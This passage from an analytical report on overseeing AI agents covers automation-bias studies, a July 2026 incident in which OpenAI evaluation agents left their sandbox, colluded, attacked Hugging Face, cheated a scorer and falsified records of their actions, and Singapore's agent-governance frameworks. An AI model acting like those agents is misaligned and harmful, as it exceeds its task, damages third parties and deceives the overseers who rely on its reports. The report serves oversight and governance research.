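These recommendations are sensible, but Passi and Singh did not test them. Their examples come from one laboratory, where the team was looking for failures and had the expertise to recognise them. The fly case shows that an agent can reach an acceptable answer by an unacceptable method, but not how often this happens.

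*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a similar problem in software development. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits, planned with agents, watched them work and reviewed the results, but they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that code was correct. Because Passi co-wrote both studies, the second is not fully independent support for the first.

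### Experiments on missed errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to study the problem. They gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where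 a defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases produced test results that could expose the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. As with the flies, people had to know what could go wrong before they could choose a useful check.

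A visible failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the idea that success makes people complacent, although the second figure comes from just six people.

One proposed remedy, a clearer record of the agent's work, may increase trust without improving judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is close to what Passi and Singh ask of builders. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the standard display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than users of the standard display. The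 study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

Setting rules in advance also had disappointing results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the user's request. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of these. Among those who first wrote their own rules, the rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

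The rule-writers mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Not every approval was a lapse. All 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked for permission to call the airport and confirm a flight agreed, perhaps because they found this helpful.

Experiments like these may exaggerate automation bias, because participants have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none all used experts doing realistic tasks. The laboratory's scientists, whose reputations depend on their results, may therefore be better overseers than the average participant.

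### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. When a machine does most of the work, its operator gets less practice and so is less able to take over in the rare cases when the machine fails.

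Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves plans that sound fluent and confident. If the builder treats those approvals as successes when training the agent, the agent learns to write plans that are easy to approve, which gives the overseer even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues propose more specific remedies than Passi and Singh do. Builders could ask users to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, or plant known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Deployers could rotate staff, enforce breaks and have experts regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

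They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference may make adapting harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done in the first. Some of this gain may have come from practice with the tasks, but the improvement suggests that feedback can improve oversight.

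The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for lapses in attention. An experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot show whether a scientist's judgement declines over several years of working with agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite early studies of AI use and research on skill loss with other kinds of automation, but they present no new data and do not show that the training loop has occurred in a real product.

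### The case for automated review

Software might be better than people at approving agents' actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts because of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

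The testers would also have added little to the automated review. They blocked only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and other evidence also suggests that people tire of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. Users had switched the prompts off in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompts did not make clear what the command would do.

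Automated review helps less if it only passes the decision back to a tired person. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users still approved 46% of them. To benefit from automated review, an organisation may have to let the software refuse some actions outright.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

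Anthropic's automated reviewer checks for commands that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. Those criteria would not have flagged the agent that used one fly to represent the group, because its analysis deleted nothing and sent nothing out. Catching the mistake took someone who knew how the laboratory calculates an average. Automated review could give such experts more time for questions of method. People may take these questions more seriously than individual permission requests, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of those requests.

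## How OpenAI handled warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Someone who notices a problem with an agent also has to tell a person who can and will stop it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, but each time the work continued or soon restarted.

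OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what its models could do in a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents taking the test communicated with one another without authorisation, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

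### Three warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI gave the main dates in a technical report in August and later set out to fill most of the gaps in the last column.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent use an improvised message board, and had seen unauthorised internet access | Work continued | A rule for passing such observations on |
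| 27 June | Security responders had traced suspicious network activity to the evaluation, whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping was not required | A rule that such behaviour is a reason to stop |
| 5 July | Responders had found that someone had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials | Knowledge of the message board among the leaders of the response |
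| 7 July | The leaders knew that staff had repaired the service | Evaluations restarted | A review of the agents' behaviour |
| 11–13 July | Nobody knew about the intrusion | Nothing | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| 19–21 July | Responders had traced a new alert to the evaluation, and then to Hugging Face | They stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI went public on 21 July | A quick way to find every running copy of the model |

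Ignorance cannot fully explain the advice of 27 June, because by then the responders knew which evaluation was causing the activity and that its agents were exchanging messages through a shared service. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response knew less than some OpenAI staff had known in June. They were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant.

OpenAI has not published the reasons for the June advice. A charitable explanation is that the evaluation asked agents to break into software, so a security alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. If so, alerts from such a test are of little use unless someone decides beforehand which behaviour goes beyond the task.

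OpenAI does not say who made the decision on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. It had the means to stop the evaluation. On 20 July, within about a day of the new alert, responders were ending the active runs and had begun to block the test from running. Stopping the research model everywhere took longer. OpenAI reported that the model's workloads had shut down by 23 July, but staff found another version from the same family still running and stopped it on 29 July.

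Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, and announced the breach on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents had also attacked. While investigating that alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

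OpenAI's security tools raised the alarm on 27 June, before the July intrusion, but OpenAI did not discover the intrusion itself for about a week. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which is true of the intrusion. However, more alarms would have achieved little if staff had responded as they did to the June one. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) puts more weight on governance and missed warnings, which fits the dates better.

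### Four views of the same agents

Ranjit Singh, who co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that people did not connect the warnings because each group saw a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behaviour, a security system could register suspicious use of credentials, and an engineer could see a faulty service, while Hugging Face saw an attack.

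Each view suggests a different remedy. The researcher might correct the task, the security team might change the credentials, and the engineer might restore the service. All three could do their jobs well without anyone asking whether the whole evaluation should continue. Singh argues that hiring more reviewers would not solve this unless somebody combines their findings. A reviewer can understand everything one agent did and still miss that its discovery helped hundreds of others.

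Singh also argues that repairing a service can seem like enough reason to continue. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff closed the weakness they had found and tightened access to the service. This dealt with the route the agents had used but did not address their readiness to look for one. On 8 July, a day after the restart, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board.

Singh compares this to the "normalisation of deviance", a term that the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had found damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights. Each time they judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made it easier to do so again. In Vaughan's account, most of the people involved thought they were following the rules, but what they accepted as normal had gradually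 changed. This differs from the familiar story that managers ignored a warning.

The comparison fits the restart better than it fits the whole sequence. Normalisation requires people to remember the earlier problems and treat them as precedents, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. What happened between May and July is closer to what Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from seeing information that others hold. To find out whether normalisation also contributed, an investigator would need to ask the on-call staff whether earlier odd behaviour by agents had made the June alert seem routine.

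The remedy depends on the cause. If staff had come to accept bad behaviour, they need fixed limits that they cannot reinterpret under pressure. If they lacked information, they need a person or team that receives every report about the same agents. Singh's recommendation is closer to the second remedy but includes some of the first. A safety team would assess the findings of research and security staff before work resumed, and could refuse to approve a restart. The company would also have to record its evidence and reasons for restarting, so that others could examine them later.

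### What the model, the company and the surroundings contributed

Technical robustness failed first in the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

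Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents METR examined that were active on the message board around the start of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Some agents declined, and a few tried to obstruct the others. The agents already had a way to produce the answers the test required, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. They thought the scorer might check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

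At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined also contained falsified records of the agents' own actions. The trials were small, and in the cases METR saw, the falsification was meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. Even so, an organisation that uses an agent's records to oversee it cannot assume those records are accurate.

Singh objects to describing the agents as "going rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the company that set the conditions. The objection is fair, but the agents went far beyond the discretion that a goal could reasonably give them. A model that stopped at the limits of its task would not have attacked anyone, however badly OpenAI handled its alerts.

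Poor communication within OpenAI, a problem of **organisational governance**, may have made the model less robust as well as affecting the response. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of them. The late-May sighting came while OpenAI was training such models. If the report had reached the right people, they might have corrected the training as well as the test environment.

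OpenAI also chose which safeguards to run. In tests after the incident, it found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. How a company sets up a model can therefore greatly change how dangerous it is, which supports the interaction reading of the socio-technical argument. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale, since by a crude calculation it would still leave seven of the 700 attackers.

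OpenAI left the safeguards off because it wanted to know what the model could do without them. But testing a model without its safeguards requires stronger protections around the test. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not that of the agents in this evaluation.

**Environmental context** included the other agents, which shared discoveries and drew newcomers into the attack. It also included passwords that strangers had left exposed on the public internet and flaws in other companies' software. These weaknesses made the attack easier, but they are common, and OpenAI had to expect them. Hugging Face's response limited the harm.

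OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion of 11–13 July, despite the model's faults, by stopping the evaluation on 27 June or by not restarting it on 7 July. But stopping would only have postponed the danger unless the company then changed the model, its training or the test environment.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly in how much blame it accepts. It concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says in the accompanying article that they "should have".

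OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. Unauthorised coordination between agents is among the behaviours that may trigger escalation. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody had found a sufficient reason to stop it. The most important new rule reverses that default for the most severe alerts. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

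OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert would have prevented the breach only if the people who received it had acted on it, so the 30-minute rule matters as much as the monitor.

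In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Four days later, on 20 September, another agent, this one in training, gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work.

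Detection had clearly improved, but OpenAI was still slow to decide to stop. If this alert belonged to the most severe class, the delay was about five times as long as the August rule allows. OpenAI was much more cautious about restarting than in July, when it had resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days after opening a security incident. This time it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, found the cause and added two independent barriers.

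Control Room, OpenAI's stop system with the 35-second limit, shortens only the last part of such a delay, between the stop order and the halt. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to write a stop function into each experiment. It also stops output if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI uses it to track every research workload that runs a model, which should make staff less likely to overlook a copy, as they did in July.

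OpenAI also changed what a team must show before work continues. In September, its early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, included investigating misalignment incidents. Under the policy it published in November, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. Any employee may propose that the company disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, an internal safety advisory group decides.

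These reviews could catch a mistake like the one on 7 July, when staff repaired a service without reassessing the agents. Their weakness is that OpenAI employees carry them out. The advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who also bear the consequences of delay. A board committee at the OpenAI Foundation oversees the process and is more independent, but still part of the organisation. Singh's proposal would go further by letting the safety team withhold approval for a restart.

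### What outside investigators could examine

Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded more details after OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident. By 29 July, OpenAI had agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had planned for them to work at its offices for two days, but invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps.

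The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. In this case it received some of it:

| Access METR wants | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | It could not run the main one, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 long transcripts, with a small part of the activity missing |
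| Interviews with staff | Staff answered its questions |
| Searches of the training data | The origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope |

There was also so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to classify transcripts. METR checked some of the results and found falsified records that the model had missed.

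The agreed scope of METR's investigation is a bigger limitation than its access. Forlini reports that OpenAI confined the investigation to 7–13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. On METR's dates, the advice of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the seven agreed questions covered how OpenAI's staff had handled warnings. The scope also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. As a result, almost everything known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI, although the evidence about the agents is fairly strong.

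OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. One critic objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The critic called for investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after a crash.

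METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes a removal. It also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction choices, but METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

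The admission confirms that dependence on a company's goodwill can affect what an investigator writes, although it is unusually candid and the findings about OpenAI's agents are unflattering. Singh wants outside evaluators to have more time, protection when their conclusions are unwelcome, and a remit that includes the company's decisions. OpenAI has backed a provision for mandatory independent verification in a proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act. Its usefulness after an incident would depend on whether it lets investigators question the staff who allowed work to continue. The NTSB did not need Uber's invitation to examine how the company supervised its drivers, and it published its findings without Uber's approval.

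## Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents

OpenAI tightened its rules on who can stop or restart an agent only after its agents had attacked another company. Singapore's government advises organisations to settle such questions before they deploy an agent. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement of 22 January, calls the framework the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. The framework is published by a government body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Version 1.5, the current text of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May 2026 and was updated in June.

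The framework applies to organisations that build their own agents and to those that buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the legal news site Conventus Law notes.

### The four parts of the framework

The first part is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. IMDA separates what makes a failure severe, such as access to sensitive data or actions that nobody can undo, from what makes it likely, such as a complex task or exposure to untrusted websites. The organisation then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs. For example, the drug company MSD lets agents that come with a vendor's software operate only within that software by default.

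Singapore's IMDA lists five kinds of bad outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Each organisation has to judge for itself how much risk it is taking. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that Singapore does not sort systems into risk classes, unlike the EU's AI Act.

Dayos, a business software company, scored every type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes fixes that an engineer must approve for another 30%, and is not used for the riskiest 10%. Dayos lets the agent handle password resets alone because it considers them fully reversible. However, if a reset goes to the wrong person, reversing it does not undo what an intruder read in the meantime.

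The second part is to make people accountable. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. A person approves actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent, because a low rate may mean they approve everything. The rate is hard to interpret on its own. If an agent makes mistakes in 1% of cases and its reviewer catches them all, the override rate is 1%. If it makes mistakes in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches a tenth of them, the rate is also 1%.

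The third part covers technical controls. IMDA prefers fixed limits over written instructions, so an organisation should block a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. If no approver can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. Before deployment, organisations should test the whole workflow as well as the final answer. The consultancy Knovel did this for a property company's internal agent, using seven accounts with different access rights. For instance, testers used an account limited to property data to ask indirectly about a hotel's revenue, then compared the answer with what an authorised user received.

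The fourth part concerns end users. People who deal with an organisation's agent should know that it is an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training in how agents fail, which gives them some of the knowledge needed for effective oversight.

### What version 1.5 added

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revision added the risks of several agents interacting, and made system complexity and reliance on an outside party's agent factors in risk assessment. It also added advice on override rates, reviewing changes and keeping staff able to do critical work by hand. Fifteen case studies show how organisations apply the advice.

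One describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them or to run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, while approval to run shell commands is permanent for the project or command. That seems the wrong way round, since a shell command can also change or delete files.

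Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring approved commands. If a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require approval again. The safety of permanent approval therefore depends on how well the software detects suspicious commands.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent proposes to back up a database and describes this as a "read-only operation". The command leaves the original database unchanged but creates a second copy of everything in it, which is what a reviewer most needs to know if the data is sensitive.

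GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, contributed a case study on introducing coding agents in phases. It gave its employees Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. At first, employees could use the agents only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, built a way to connect to approved MCP servers and staged attacks to test its safeguards.

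The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published version 1.5, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech's own developers get the approved MCP connections first, so new users do not receive new tools at the same time.

GovTech also made some controls less burdensome after the first phase. Users can now choose a sandbox in which the agent runs some commands without constantly asking for approval. This may well be safer, because people quickly tire of permission prompts. However, the case study does not specify what results would have made GovTech delay the second phase. Without such criteria, a phased rollout can proceed on schedule regardless of the results.

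### From principles to controls

IMDA's advice leaves a development team to work out which controls its own agent needs. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer a method for this called the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which GovTech maintains. It traces risks to three sources:

- **Components:** the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.
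- **Design:** how agents connect to one another, what each may access, and how people monitor them.
- **Capabilities:** what the system can do without further human action, such as running code or making payments.

GovTech's *Introducing the ARC Framework* defines a capability as an action together with the tool or resource that enables it. To run code, for example, an agent needs both permission and a program that can execute it. An organisation can therefore remove a capability by taking away either part. An agent with search software but no network connection cannot search the internet, but it would gain that capability if someone connected it to the network, without any change to the model.

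Each risk in the ARC register must come from one of the three sources, arise through a recognised type of failure and lead to a safety or security hazard. The types of failure are a fault in the agent, manipulation by an outsider, and a fault in a tool or resource. GovTech's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls. Some controls are compulsory, others are standard practice that teams may adapt, and the rest are for high-risk systems.

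Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and address only those above a threshold. In one of Khoo and colleagues' examples, an agent that researches topics on the web faces 38 risks, of which ten pass the threshold and lead to 17 controls. They count 48 risks for their other example, a coding agent. That is more than the register contains, so the numbers probably come from different versions.

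The choice of threshold can exclude the most severe risks. In its worked example of a fact-checking agent, GovTech's *For AI Developers* keeps only risks that score above 3 × 3 for impact and likelihood. Read literally, this excludes a catastrophic but very unlikely risk, which scores 5 × 1 = 5. GovTech's *For Governance Teams* suggests a stricter rule for cautious organisations, including government bodies. This rule keeps every risk with an impact of at least 4, however unlikely, and any risk that scores at least 3 on both scales.

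### A benefits office as an example

Suppose a benefits office pays $600 a month to each of 5,000 households, or $3 million a month. Its agent reads application files and sends the payments. The risks below come from the ARC register, and the controls are adapted from it. The register does not assign owners, so the last column follows IMDA's advice to divide responsibility between teams. In practice, the office would write a person's name beside each post.

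| Capability | Risk | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | A document contains hidden instructions to the agent | Scan outside files and filter out instructions | Head of IT security |
| Read files | The agent exposes personal data | Allow access only to data that a claim requires | Records manager |
| Send payments | The agent pays without authority | Let the agent propose payments and a separate program make them | Head of payments |
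| Send payments | Payment credentials leak | Keep the credentials in the separate program | Head of IT security |

The score for unauthorised payments depends on what the office counts as one failure. On GovTech's sample scale, a loss below $10,000 has an impact of 2, so one wrong payment of $600 looks minor. But a fault that misdirects a tenth of a month's payments would cost $300,000, which has an impact of 4. Under the stricter rule, the office must deal with a risk of that impact even if it seems unlikely.

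If the agent only proposes payments, it can no longer make them, but someone still has to decide which proposals the separate program may carry out. GovTech gives two sample policies. In the first, a manager approves transactions above $1,000 and smaller ones go through automatically, so nobody would check an ordinary benefit payment. In the second, two people approve every transaction. That would mean 10,000 approvals a month, or about 167 hours at one minute each, and the reviewers would probably soon stop reading the proposals.

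A better rule for this office might require a person to check every new or changed bank account and any payment that differs from the previous month's. The office could also copy a control used by the data privacy company Terminal 3, whose agent runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. A protected hardware environment holds the account details and blocks anything outside those limits.

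With a ceiling 2% above the expected total, the benefits office could stop the agent from paying everyone twice. But the extra $60,000 would leave room for 100 false payments of $600, so the office would also need the check on bank accounts.

The most serious danger comes from combining the two capabilities. An applicant could upload a document with a hidden instruction to replace other people's account numbers, and the agent could then propose payments to the attacker. The register lists risks under separate capabilities, and Khoo and colleagues treat dangers from combined capabilities as residual risks, to consider after choosing the controls. For this agent, those dangers should be considered first. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through every step of a system and would here reveal a path from an applicant's upload to the bank.

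### From registration to retirement

The table describes the agent on one day, but both the agent and the office will change. IMDA advises registering each agent in a central list under its own identity and linking it to a responsible person or department. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework from three IBM researchers that covers an agent's whole life cycle, proposes a more detailed register. This register links each of the agent's capabilities to a risk and a concrete scenario.

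Registration should also record whom the agent acts for. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This may not be enough in a benefits office, where one officer approves claims and another releases the money so that neither can commit fraud alone. If both delegate their authority to the same agent, neither breaks the rule, but the agent can both approve a claim and release the money, which no employee is allowed to do. Using two agents with separate identities would preserve the division of duties.

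Khan and colleagues propose testing the agent before approval on scenarios drawn from the register. Their "Risk Coverage Score" combines measures such as how quickly the safeguards detect a problem and whether they contain it. The score covers only risks in the register, but realistic trials can reveal others. When Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that helped citizens apply for social assistance, the agent included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to pass on all the information it had.

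While the agent is running, AGENTSAFE checks each action against the organisation's rules. In Khan and colleagues' hospital example, the agent can open a patient's record only for the clinician responsible for that patient. If it starts to query the whole database, the system stops it and alerts a person. The benefits office could similarly limit its agent to the current month's claims.

How well monitoring works depends on the organisation's resources. For a small organisation without a central logging system, GovTech suggests storing logs in ordinary files and reviewing them by hand each week. In the benefits office, more than 1,100 payments could go out between reviews. Central logging and weekly manual review would satisfy the same entry in the register but give very different protection. This fits the interaction reading of the socio-technical argument, because the value of a technical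 control depends on the organisation that runs it.

Updates can also make an agent riskier. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review, such as a new model, a changed tool, worse performance or a new law. Small changes to the instructions get a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes how changes that each seem reasonable can add up to a large increase in a system's authority. Staff relaxed confirmation requirements because the system was reliable, raised its limits because the business case was clear, and connected it to more systems for a newly approved use. After eighteen months, the organisation was still governing it as a cautious pilot, although it now had the authority of a high-risk system. To catch this gradual change, reviewers need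 to compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the organisation first approved.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials is easier if they expire automatically. IMDA recommends time-limited permissions that the agent cannot pass on. In an emergency, the office would also have to revoke any passwords stored in other systems and find every running copy of the agent, which took OpenAI several days in July 2026. Stopping the agent can also do harm, because households may need the money for rent, so the office needs another way to pay them before it can safely switch the agent off.

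IMDA says little about retiring agents beyond removing identities that are no longer needed. The benefits office would also have to finish or reassign open claims, delete the agent's stored memory, end the vendor's access and keep the records that applicants might need for an appeal. IMDA's new advice on skills is also relevant, because if staff have forgotten how to calculate and pay benefits by hand, the office may have to keep a faulty agent running.

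### Does the guidance reduce incidents?

IMDA reports no measured effect on incidents. The quantified results in its case studies mostly concern efficiency. For example, Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, and the compliance company Cyber Sierra cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The organisations supplied the material themselves and had little reason to submit a failure. Khoo and colleagues say the ARC framework has "no empirical evaluation yet".

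Some of the advice, such as blocking tools an agent does not need, is convincing without a trial. The Google test also shows that realistic trials can find faults before the public does. The advice on human approval is less certain to work, because people often approve actions they should stop. IMDA recognises this problem and recommends auditing the reviewers, but an audit helps only if managers act on the results.

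Because the framework is voluntary, a simple comparison of organisations that do and do not follow it would be misleading. Careful organisations are probably more likely to adopt it, and they might have had fewer incidents anyway. GovTech recommends that organisations use a "comply-or-explain" approach internally, in which teams either adopt a control or justify leaving it out. Managers can then see which controls are missing, but organisations do not have to adopt the approach, whereas European law imposes some binding duties.

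GovTech could use its phased rollout to collect better evidence by keeping the basic safeguards everywhere, introducing an additional control to government agencies in random order, and comparing the number of incidents per thousand tasks. If one task in a thousand led to an incident and the control halved that rate, GovTech would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if incidents clustered in a few agencies. Coding agents across government could plausibly complete that many tasks, but the agencies would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and report incidents in the same way.

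## Australia's framework for agents that cross organisational boundaries

Singapore's guidance mostly concerns agents that an organisation can register, restrict and switch off itself. An organisation cannot do any of this to a supplier's agent, even if its own agent constantly exchanges orders with it. In August 2026 the Australian government published a framework for interactions between different organisations' agents, which it had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

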